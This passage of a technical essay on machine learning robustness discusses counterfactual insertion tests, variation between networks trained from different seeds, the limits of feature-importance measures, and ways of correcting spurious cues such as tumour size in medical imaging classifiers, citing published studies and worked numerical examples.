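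Software can do some of the checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target region and very little outside it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) rejects an edit if it alters more than 20% of the pixels, or if less than half of the altered area belongs to the object. Only 35.5% of the candidate edits in one dataset and 41.1% in another passed all the filters. People then inspected a sample, and in 93.3% of their judgments the software had removed the right object. Discarding so many edits can bias the result, because the images that remain may be those with small, isolated objects.

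For medical images, a specialist can judge whether an inserted lesion looks real. *LesionStudio* (2026) mixed 30 synthetic lesions with real ones in emission scans. A physician's ratings separated them with an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing, although the interval was wide (0.34 to 0.64). A network might still tell them apart, since networks can respond to patterns too faint for people to see. Training a small classifier to separate inserted lesions from real ones would test this directly.

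### Why there is always a response

A network produces an output for any image in the right format, so an insertion test gives a number for any concept that someone can draw, paste or photograph. The strong version of the claim about missing concepts is therefore false.

The measured response is useful even if the training data did not determine it. A hospital that already uses a particular network needs to know what that network outputs for small tumours. But the measurement does not indicate what a retrained version will do.

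### Responses outside the training range

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show how networks' outputs vary away from the training data. They generated examples with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.9, so a high value of one rarely occurred with a low value of the other. The correct output depended only on the first input. They trained 100 small neural networks on such data and mapped the standard deviation between the networks' outputs. The outputs were similar where there were training examples and differed more with distance from them. An insertion test that combines a high first input with a low second one would mostly measure these differences between networks.

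Responses can also be poorly determined inside the training range. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, 2025) trained models to predict ten-year survival using the records of 68,345 men treated for prostate cancer. They drew each response curve by setting one feature, such as cancer stage, to the same value for every test patient, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for each value.

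Doctors expect survival to fall as the stage rises. An ordinary model's response curve went up and down as the stage rose, while the curve of a second model, constrained to match that expectation, only fell. Both models had an AUC of 0.77. The ordinary model's curve was irregular both at stages with few patients and at stages with many. Ordinary test accuracy therefore cannot show which response curve a model has, even for common values of a feature.

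### Medical networks that differ only in their random seed

The best-known evidence that equally accurate networks can respond differently comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Researchers trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting weights of the last training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth.

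The AUC varied more between versions on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. The fifth camera had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, and results from small samples vary more by chance. A test that allowed for this still found a difference (z = 2.47, p = 0.007). Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

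A second case used ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions. Their accuracies varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for the extra variation in one type, with 798 images (p = 0.03), but a plausible one in another, with 437 images (p = 0.29). The researchers describe this result as exploratory.

The contrast is clearer for ordinary photographs. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. *Underspecification* thus appeared as variation between networks, beyond the general drop in accuracy.

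Newer work finds even larger differences for some properties. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change to the input would alter the network's answer. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

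### Generated X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether edited images can predict these failures. They trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from a single make of scanner, so that make's characteristics were present in every training image. They then used a generative model to redraw the test images as if they came from another make, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. They compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real X-rays from that other make.

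Across 18 classifiers, with three network designs and three seeds for each design and scanner, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93. Simple edits, such as changing contrast or sharpness, gave a correlation of at most 0.30. Performance fell when the scanner changed in one direction and rose when it changed in the other, and the generated images reproduced both results. In mammography the correlation was 0.69, and the generated images underestimated the drop.

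This method needs images of the concept that is missing from the classifier's training data. Stammel and colleagues trained the generative model on images from both scanners, although the classifiers had seen only one. Someone with no images of small tumours could not train a generator to draw them this way. Goyal and colleagues, who also used a generative model, warn that such a model can learn the same correlations as the classifier, for example by adding cars whenever it is asked for bicycles.

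### Repeating the test on retrained networks

As with TCAV scores, repeating the test on networks retrained from different random starts indicates how much of a response the data determined. Suppose five such networks give these responses, in logits, to three edits:

| Edit | Responses of the five networks | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumour, common in training | 3.4, 3.7, 3.5, 3.8, 3.6 | 3.60 | 0.16 |
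| Small tumour, absent from training | 1.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Metal clip, absent from training | 0.7, −0.9, 0.2, −0.4, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The response to the clip changes sign between networks, so the training data did not determine it, and a paper that reported only the first network's 0.7 would be reporting a chance result. The response to a small tumour is always positive, which suggests that the networks learned something from large tumours that carries over to small ones. But the size of that response varies by a factor of four, so the data did not determine its size. The response to large tumours gives a baseline for how much a response varies when the data determine it well.

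If the sign or size of a response changes between seeds, it is best treated as not fixed by the data. Agreement in sign among three networks is weak evidence that the data fixes it, because three networks would all agree 25% of the time if their responses were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. For K networks the probability is 2^(1−K), which is 6% for five and 0.2% for ten.

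*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) gives an example of how unreliable a comparison of three networks can be. In one comparison of how networks represented tissue images, two had an agreement score of 0.664, but the third's scores with them were only 0.365 and 0.376. Comparing just the first two would have made the training method look much more consistent.

A study should report each network's response as well as the mean. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small transformers trained to add numbers tend either to succeed or to fail on numbers longer than those in training, depending on the seed. If half the networks have a response of 3 and the other half 0, the mean is 1.5, which is not the response of any network.

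### Agreement that does not come from the data

Retrained networks can also agree because they share a design, as the one-layer models did in the bracket experiment. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes networks for a simulated pushing task, designed so that rotating the input rotates the output by the same amount. Because of this design, the five networks, trained from different seeds, agreed on orientations they had not seen. Their average error there was nearly the same as on orientations they had seen (a difference of −0.97 degrees, with an interval from −2.41 to 0.47). A standard design did worse on the unseen orientations.

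Models of the same design can also make the same error. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on the same kind of data as their neural networks. Away from the training examples, the forests' average output changed with the second input, although the correct output did not depend on it. Forests predict by averaging training examples, and far from the data they can only average distant ones, so retraining would reproduce the error.

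Shared pretraining is the other main reason, and it affects the retinal result. All ten retinal networks started from the same kind of ImageNet pretraining and differed only in the final stage, so the experiment may have understated the possible variation. *Underspecification* examined this directly with BERT, a language model. The researchers pretrained it five times, fine-tuned each version twenty times, and measured how closely the models' associations between professions and gender followed US employment statistics.

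In a sentence-similarity task, the correlation with those statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. It differed between the five pretrained versions by far more than chance would explain. Fine-tuning one version twenty times would have given a misleadingly narrow range. When pretraining is too expensive to repeat, using several public models with different designs and pretraining data partly solves this problem.

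### Why importance measures give a constant feature zero

Many standard tools compare an input with other examples from the training data, so the researcher does not have to invent new images or values. But because they rely on those examples, they miss any feature that is always present.

*Permutation importance* is the simplest of these tools. It shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the average loss rises. If every example has the same value, shuffling changes nothing and the importance is exactly zero. For a linear model with squared error, Hooker and Mentch give the expected total as

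2β² Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where β is the feature's weight, xᵢ its value in example i and x̄ its average. For a constant feature, every term in the sum is zero, however large β is.

*Shapley values* divide the difference between an input's output and the average output among the features. The version for concepts that Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe uses the same weights as the version for ordinary features:

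φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

Here m is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than j. For ordinary features, v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep the input's values and the others take values from background examples. If feature j has the same value in the input and in every background example, then v(S ∪ {j}) equals v(S) for every S, and feature j's Shapley value is zero.

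In the logistic model with 90% positive examples, removing the constant feature shifts the logit by 1.10, yet both measures are zero because of the choice of background. For a linear logit, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value in the input and its average in the background. This gives 1.10 × (1 − 1) = 0 when the background is the training data, and 1.10 × (1 − 0) = 1.10 when it consists of examples that lack the feature. A background from outside the training data therefore solves the problem, but someone has to know which feature to leave out.

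Retraining without the feature also gives zero in this model, because the bias replaces the feature's contribution to the intercept. This result correctly shows that the data can be fitted without the feature, but it does not describe the original network, whose output still changes when the feature disappears.

Response curves have the same weakness if they use only observed values. Vallon and colleagues' recipe starts by listing the values that occur in the dataset, and a constant feature has only one. Gradients can fail too. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model contains a threshold far from all the data, the gradient can be small at every observed point even though crossing the threshold would greatly change the output. A network that had only seen tumours over 30 millimetres might have such a threshold at 10 millimetres, and only an insertion test with smaller tumours would reveal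 it.

### Shuffling and extrapolation

When a feature does vary but is tied to another, shuffling it creates combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men in a dataset with both sex and pregnancy. The measured importance then depends on how the model extrapolates. *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, a later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper with Zhou as a third author, describes this problem.

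They tested the effect with ten inputs whose true weights they knew. The first five had equal weights. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above the other three for both random forests and neural networks, and often above an input whose true weight was 20% larger. The ranking stayed right for a linear model, which extrapolates correctly here.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to Shapley values and proposes restricted shuffles. One of its methods predicts each feature from the others, shuffles only the part it cannot predict, and converts the result back to the feature's original scale, so that every new value lies within the observed range. This keeps the comparison close to the data, but the method can never test a value absent from the training data.

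Unrestricted and restricted shuffles give different results in the example where all tumours are large and healthy scans have none. In the earlier model of this example, with c = 1, tumour tissue and size each added 2.20 to the logit. With equal numbers of tumour and healthy scans, an unrestricted shuffle of size moves about half the scans to a logit of 0, because a tumour loses its size signal or a healthy scan gains one, so size looks important. A restricted shuffle changes nothing, because tissue predicts size perfectly, so the measured importance of size is zero.

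Hooker and Mentch are right that we learn little from the unrestricted result about the relationship in the data, since the data contain no such scans. But those scans are the ones that matter to someone who has to find out whether this network would miss small tumours. An advantage of an insertion test is that the researcher chooses the combination and can check that it is realistic. Shuffling produces both possible combinations, such as a small tumour, and impossible ones, such as a large tumour without tumour tissue.

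### Synthetic images with known rules

With real scans, nobody knows exactly what the correct response curve is. In a synthetic dataset, the researcher writes the rule that determines the label, so they can compare the network's response with it. Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FunnyNodules*, generate simplified grey images that resemble lung nodules. Six attributes describe each nodule: roundness, spikes along the edge, edge sharpness, size, brightness, and whether it has an internal structure. A rule combines them into a score from 1 to 5, which the network has to predict.

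To test a network, they change one attribute and keep the others and the random seed fixed, with 100 samples for each variation. The effect of an attribute a is

Δ(a) = E[f(x with a at its maximum) − f(x with a at its minimum)].

The causal concept effect here is the difference in response between the two ends of the scale. For the spikes, the true difference was 1.4 and that of a network called HierViT was 1.628, so the network had learned the right direction but responded somewhat too strongly.

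Roundness was harder to learn because its effect depends on internal structure. In nodules without internal structure, a high value adds 2 to the score and a low value subtracts 2. In nodules with it, the effect is reversed. The networks learned only the first half of this rule. Yet with 1,800 training images, all five network designs predicted the score to within one point in at least 95% of test cases, and ResNet-50 did so in all of them. An error of two points would count as wrong, so nodules to which the second half applies were probably rare in the test set. The response curves showed the fault because only roundness and internal structure were varied, while the other attributes were held at a middle value.

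All six attributes vary in these training images, so the experiments test whether a network learned a rule it had data for. Other synthetic datasets contain constant features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses brain scans of healthy adults with three to five artificial lesions added to each image. The presence of lesions therefore never varies, and the label depends on whether they are compact or irregular. One could remove the lesions and measure how the network's output changes, but the labeling rule gives no correct label for an image without lesions.

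The nodule generator avoids that difficulty. If every training nodule had the maximum size, the rule would still give a correct score for small ones, so researchers could compare networks trained from several seeds with the rule as well as with one another. This would show whether networks that agree have extended the rule correctly or made the same mistake, which real data cannot show.

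## Adding the missing variation and retraining

Retraining networks on the same skewed data can show whether the data determined a response, but not whether the skew caused it. The networks might all respond weakly to small tumours because such tumours were rare in training, or because they are hard to see. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the mix of tumour sizes and train again.

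### A retrained control for tumour size

Suppose a hospital has 80 scans with small tumours and several hundred with large ones. The researcher keeps 20 of the small-tumour scans for testing and builds two training sets of 240 scans each:

| Training set | Healthy | Large tumour | Small tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 120 | 114 | 6 |
| Balanced | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The experiment then has four steps:

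1. Train five networks on each set, with the same design, pretraining and number of steps but different random starting weights.
2. Run the same insertion test on all ten, using the same pasted tumours, healthy scans and sham edits.
3. Plot a response curve for each network, and compare the averages and the spread of the two groups.
4. Count how many of the 20 real small tumours each network finds.

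Because the sets are equally large, extra data cannot explain a difference. The small and large tumours should also come from the same scanners, or the balanced set would add variation in scanners as well as in tumour size.

| Response to small tumours | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Equally weak in both groups | Small tumours are hard to detect, whatever the mixture |
| Weak after skewed training, strong after balanced training | The skew caused the weak response |
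| Weak after skewed training, somewhat stronger after balanced training | Both contributed, and the gap between the curves estimates the skew's share |
| Inconsistent after skewed training, consistent after balanced training | The skewed data did not determine the response |

The edits could also cause an equally weak response, for example if shrinking a tumour removes its texture. The real small tumours in the fourth step help rule this out.

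Comparing five networks per group can reveal only a fairly large effect. If responses within each group have a standard deviation of 0.46 logits, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 0.29. A difference below about 0.7 logits could then easily be due to chance.

The researcher should also record the logits themselves, because subtracting the sham edit removes any effect of the bias. In the earlier model based on tumour area, with a weight of 20, a small tumour adds 4 to the logit whether 5 or 50 of the 100 training tumours were small. But the bias differs, so the final logit is 0.2 with 5 small tumours and 1.6 with 50, which gives probabilities of 0.55 and 0.83. The response curves would be identical even though the skew had made small tumours harder to detect.

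Networks trained on 240 scans may also behave differently from the hospital's original network, which was trained on more data. If the skewed group's curves resemble the original network's curve, the result is more likely to apply to the original network.

### Liver tumours with and without tiny examples

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the closest existing experiment in *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation*. They wrote a program that draws artificial tumours into CT scans of healthy livers, trained networks on the resulting scans, and tested them on real tumours. In one comparison, they left the smallest tumours out of the training data and kept the rest of the program the same. For real tumours under 5 millimetres in radius, *sensitivity*, the share of tumours a network finds, was 33.4% without the smallest tumours in the training data and 61.8% with them.

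Visibility alone cannot explain this difference, because the test tumours were the same. The networks trained without tiny tumours still found a third of the small ones, so some of what they learned from larger tumours carried over. But Hu and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

They also ran an insertion test on three public models that other researchers had trained on real liver tumours. The models performed well when shape, location and texture changed, but made errors on tumours smaller or larger than those in their training data. Very large tumours should not be hard to see, so the errors on them suggest that the range of sizes in training also mattered, unless the largest artificial tumours looked unrealistic.

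### Why reweighting cannot fill an empty cell

If a retrained control shows that the skew caused the problem, the same change to the data can fix it. The missing variation can come from new real cases, extra weight on rare cases already in the data, or synthetic images. New cases are the most reliable source, but early tumours often cause no symptoms, so hospitals have few scans of them.

*Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each rare example by a number above 1. *Resampling* has a similar effect by showing the network those examples more often. To remove the association between two features, each example can receive the weight

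weight = expected count / actual count,

where the expected count is the number of examples its cell would contain if the features were independent. For small benign tumours in the invented brain collection with the empty cell, the expected count is 200 × 90/400 = 45. The actual count is 90, so the weight is 0.5. The table gives the actual count, the weight and the weighted total for every cell.

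| Diagnosis | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 90 × 0.50 = 45 | 80 × 0.75 = 60 | 30 × 3.17 = 95 |
| Malignant | 0 × 45/0 | 40 × 1.50 = 60 | 160 × 0.59 = 95 |

The medium and large columns are now balanced, but every small tumour is still benign. The weight for small malignant tumours would be 45/0, which is undefined, and there are no such scans to apply it to, so the loss still contains no term for them.

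Reweighting can also fail when a cell is nearly empty. With 95 large tumours and 5 small ones, each small tumour needs a weight of 19. The usual formula for the effective number of examples gives

(Σw)² / Σw² = 190² / (95 + 5 × 19²) = 19,

so the 100 weighted scans provide about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. If a large network memorises the five small tumours, multiplying their near-zero errors by 19 also makes little difference.

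### Synthetic small tumours

Synthetic images can supply the missing variation, and several groups have tried this with CT scans. In *Synthetic Data as Validation*, Hu, Yuille and Zhou (2023) compared networks trained on 25 scans with real liver tumours to networks trained on 25 healthy scans with artificial tumours added. They also replaced the validation set, the images used to decide which version of a network to keep. The original set had five scans with real tumours. The new one had 50 healthy scans, each used with a small, a medium and a large artificial tumour, one at a time.

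*FreeTumor* (Wu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset of 161,310 CT scans, of which 2.3% had labelled tumours. The researchers trained a generator to add artificial tumours to the other scans. Adding these tumours to the training data raised sensitivity for tumours under 20 millimetres in diameter by an average of 16.4 percentage points. The table gives sensitivity for small tumours in the two liver studies.

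| Study | Small tumours | Change in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Label-Free Liver Tumor Segmentation* | Liver, radius under 5 mm | Tiny artificial tumours added | 33.4% | 61.8% |
| *Synthetic Data as Validation* | Liver, radius under 5 mm, same source as training | Artificial tumours replaced real ones | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| *Synthetic Data as Validation* | Liver, radius under 5 mm, other hospitals | Artificial tumours replaced real ones | 33.9% | 52.3% |

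Only the comparison in the first row isolates the effect of adding small tumours. *Synthetic Data as Validation* changed both the training and the validation data, and Wu and colleagues enlarged the training data more than fortyfold. Part of the gains in these two studies could come from more varied scans or a better choice of network.

*Early Detection and Localization of Pancreatic Cancer by Label-Free Tumor Synthesis* (2023) reports a similar result for the pancreas. Networks trained on artificial tumours were better at detecting tumours under 20 millimetres than networks trained on real ones, which the paper attributes to generating more small tumours than occur in practice.

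The more recent *MATS* (2026) generates tumours in the pancreas, liver and kidney. It adds as many artificial cases as there are real ones, and most of the competing methods, including one that pastes in real tumour texture, add the same number. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the artificial tumours' quality from the effect of their number. However, the main test set in *MATS* balances tumours by cystic content, blood supply and density rather than by size.

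On healthy livers from three other collections, the networks that Hu, Chen and colleagues trained on artificial tumours raised fewer false alarms than the networks trained on real ones. Their higher sensitivity to small tumours therefore does not seem to come from outputting "tumour" more readily, which can also increase false alarms.

### New cues in synthetic images

Artificial tumours can introduce a new spurious cue. If all the large tumours in training are real and all the small ones are artificial, any trace the generator leaves is present in every small tumour. A network could learn to recognise the trace and still miss real small tumours.

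In the liver experiments, the results depended heavily on how the program drew the tumours. When it gave every tumour a sharp, perfectly elliptical outline, networks found only 26.4% of the small real tumours, even though the training data included tiny ones. These networks may have learned to look for sharp outlines. Networks trained on realistic tumours without any tiny ones found 33.4%. Either blurring the edges of the elliptical tumours or deforming their shapes was enough to raise that share above 50%.

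Wu and colleagues asked 13 radiologists to tell real tumours from artificial ones in a set of 90, half of them artificial. The radiologists were right 60.8% of the time, which is better than guessing, so some of the artificial tumours had visible faults. The researchers had trained the generator with a second network that classified tumours as real or artificial, and they used this second network to discard unconvincing examples.

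Generating tumours of every size reduces the risk, because the generator's traces then don't indicate size. Passing patches of healthy tissue through the same software also helps, because the traces then don't indicate a tumour. The final test should use real small tumours, as these studies did, because a network that relies on the traces would do badly on them.

A generator also needs information about what small tumours look like. If it learns only from large tumours, it has to extrapolate to small ones, just like the classifier it is meant to help. Hu, Chen and colleagues took this information from medical knowledge, for instance that small liver tumours are nearly round and that blood vessels do not usually pass through them.

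### Retraining only the last layer

Sometimes a network already represents the right feature but gives it too little weight. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed a low-compute repair for this case, now known as *deep feature reweighting*. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last layer on a small dataset in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. In ResNet-18, this means adjusting about a thousand of the roughly 11 million weights.

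Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the method with far fewer examples than the original experiments, which they say used a balanced set a quarter of the size of the training data. In most of their tests, Delzer and Bender used 32 images, eight for each combination of class and cue.

Gains in *average group accuracy*, the mean accuracy over the four combinations, varied widely. On artificial images of squares, it rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. On tissue slides, where the hospital's staining was the cue, it rose from 55.3% to 63.2%. The largest gain, from 72.5% to 82.7%, was on a dataset with 93 images per combination.

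As in the tumour example, size is the spurious cue in that dataset. It contains 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, and the task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, but 117 of them are small, and 155 of the resting ones are large. Accuracy on the worst combination of type and size rose from 48.1% to 70.8% after the repair.

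The number of images is only part of the explanation. Delzer and Bender took the balanced sets from the original training data, and in most cases the network had memorised all 32 images and already classified them correctly. The loss was close to zero, so the last layer had almost nothing to learn. On the follicle images, the network started at 81.6% accuracy, so its errors still produced a useful gradient. A few counterexamples are more likely to help if the network has not trained on them before.

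Last-layer retraining also depends on the features that the earlier layers compute, and the block-by-block experiments by Tsoy and Konstantinov showed that skewed data can damage these features. If the earlier layers no longer carry the texture of a small tumour, retraining the last layer cannot restore it.

### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender compared this method with four others under difficult conditions. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the rarest combinations had only eight images in training and two in validation. The other four methods work as follows:

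- *Group DRO* gives more weight during training to whichever combination has the highest loss.
- *P-ClArC* fixes the component of the activations along the cue's concept activation vector at its average for images without the cue.
- *RR-ClArC* retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer, and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data under its original label.

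The table gives average group accuracy in percent. In the first four datasets, the cue matched the class in 98% of the training images.

| Task (spurious cue) | Before | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
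| Cancer in tissue (hospital) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Growing follicles (size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best overall, but unlike the other methods, it had a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender is one of CFKD's developers. In a second version of the tissue data, where the cue predicted only one of the classes, CFKD left accuracy unchanged at 75.4%, while last-layer retraining raised it to 81.8%. Delzer and Bender trained only one starting network per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance.

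The methods also differ in what they need from the data. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO need examples of every combination of class and cue, so they can't be used when one is missing. The two ClArC methods need at least one class that contains images both with and without the cue. CFKD can create the missing combination, and its developers reported that it helped even when the cue matched the class perfectly. But if every training tumour is large, its generator may not be able to produce a small one.

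All the methods except CFKD also require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to generate these labels automatically by grouping images by the regions that had influenced the network. This worked well for the squares but produced no usable labels for gender. In the tissue data, some groups reflected a black bar across a few images rather than the hospital's staining. For the follicles, the labels were 63% to 97% accurate, and using them, RR-ClArC lowered average group accuracy from its starting value to 68.8%.

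With only two validation images of a rare combination, measured accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers often could not tell which version of a repaired network was best, and sometimes chose a poor one. Rare cases are therefore needed for validation as well as training. *Synthetic Data as Validation* uses artificial tumours in validation for the same reason.

### Removing a concept and retraining

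The cues a network uses are easier to find in a *concept bottleneck model*, which first scores an image for a list of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "forest", and then predicts the class from those scores. A user can read the list and delete any concept that should not affect the prediction.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested whether removing unwanted concepts is enough without retraining. The models had learned to tell water birds from land birds using photographs in which the background usually matched the bird. Six people then removed background concepts from these models. The table gives accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each model classified least accurately. The Post-hoc CBM uses concepts described in words, and PIP-Net uses patches of training images.

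| Treatment | Post-hoc CBM | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 74.4% |
| Removed, then retrained on the same data | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| Removed, then retrained on reweighted data | 55.6% | 74.2% |
| Removed, then retrained on reweighted and altered data | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Deleting the concepts made the Post-hoc CBM worse, probably because it had relied on them and had few others to use. Ordinary retraining led the model to use the background again through other concepts. After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", the model gave high weights to "water" and "bamboo". Using the background still helped the model fit the training data, and the remaining concepts still carried information about it.

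The reweighting uses the model's own scores for the deleted concepts. Enouen and Galhotra shuffled the labels to break their link with these scores, then trained a classifier to tell shuffled score-label pairs from real ones. If the classifier gives a probability η that an example's pair is shuffled, the example's weight is η/(1 − η). With a perfect classifier, this weight equals the ratio of expected to actual counts, so empty cells cause the same problem.

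To supply some of the missing combinations, they also mixed background images into low-weight photographs and kept the bird's label. The effect varied a good deal between sessions. For the Post-hoc CBM, the standard deviation was about 15 percentage points with reweighting and 16 with both changes. This model's earlier layers stayed fixed, so the gain from reweighting shows that adjusting only the last layer can help when the existing features are good enough.

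### Generative classifiers and masked images

Unlike the repairs so far, a *generative classifier* doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. It learns how likely an input x is under each class y and picks the class with the highest p(x | y)p(y). The model described earlier that predicts a comment's words from its label is an example. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared generative classifiers with standard training and with a method that balanced the classes but not the cues.

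| Dataset | Standard | Balanced classes | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 32.2% | 31.6% | 79.4% |
| Blond hair | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images | 27.5% | 26.1% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The figures are accuracies on the worst group or, for the tissue images, on a hospital absent from training. The generative classifier did best on all five, but its ordinary accuracy was lower than that of standard training for blond hair (91.2% against 92.4%) and, as noted earlier, for toxic comments. An image classifier of this kind also has to add noise to each picture many times and measure how well it can remove the noise under every possible class, which takes more computation than Li, Kumar and Pathak consider practical at present.

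Taken as a whole, these datasets included some examples in which the cue and the class did not match. But if every training tumour is large, a generative classifier has no example of a small one either. It has to extrapolate to estimate how likely a scan of a small tumour is under each class, and the data do not guarantee that the estimate will be higher for "tumour".

Masking is another way to create variation without naming a cue in advance. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for image regions whose removal moves a network towards a competing class. They blur or fill these regions, keep the original label, and train on both versions, so that the network has to use the remaining evidence. They report accuracy gains of 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same kinds of objects.

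Masking could help when a caption appears on every training image, because it creates the caption-free images that the training data lacks. It is less suitable for tumour size, because masking a whole tumour removes the reason for the label, and masking part of one does not produce a realistic small tumour.

### When the data contain no variation

If a feature never varies and no new images are available, retraining cannot reveal which rule is right, but it can produce several rules that fit. Take the earlier model in which a tumour adds a tissue signal v and a large tumour also adds a size signal wc. Training determines only their sum, V = 4.39, and the logit for a healthy scan, −2.20. All of these solutions fit the training data equally well:

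| Solution | v | wc | Probability for a small tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue only | 4.39 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Half each | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.50 |
| Size only | 0 | 4.39 | 0.10 |
| Size counts against a tumour | 8.79 | −4.39 | 0.999 |

Ordinary training can find the same solution repeatedly, as it did for the one-layer models in the bracket experiment. To find other solutions, a researcher can train two networks together and penalise them for agreeing on extra, unlabelled scans:

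total loss = L₁ + L₂ + k × mean[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

L₁ and L₂ are the networks' losses on the labelled training data, and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities of a tumour in an extra scan. The bracket is the probability that their answers match, and k sets the strength of the penalty. For a small tumour, this probability is 0.82 if both networks use only tissue, and 0.18 if one uses tissue and the other uses size. The penalty therefore favours a pair with different rules.

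The extra scans must include cases on which the rules disagree, such as small tumours. On scans like those in training, networks that fit the labels must agree, so penalising agreement would only make them less accurate. If there are no unlabelled scans of small tumours, edited images can be used instead, though editing may introduce new cues.

The result is a set of candidate networks and a list of scans on which they disagree. All the candidates fit the training labels, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. Preferring the simplest rule isn't a reliable way to choose either, because size may be simpler to extract than tissue. Enouen and Galhotra mention a related approach by Donnelly and colleagues, in which a user can remove unwanted concepts without retraining by choosing from a set of similarly accurate models. That choice also depends on what the user knows.

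Very little outside information may be enough to distinguish the tissue rule from the size rule. If a radiologist labels one small-tumour scan "tumour", that label is nine times as probable under the tissue rule as under the size rule (0.90 against 0.10). With two such scans and independent labelling errors, the ratio is 81. But these scans do not rule out the last solution in the table, which gives small tumours an even higher probability. Rejecting that solution requires a further judgement, such as that a larger area of the same tissue should not make a tumour less likely.
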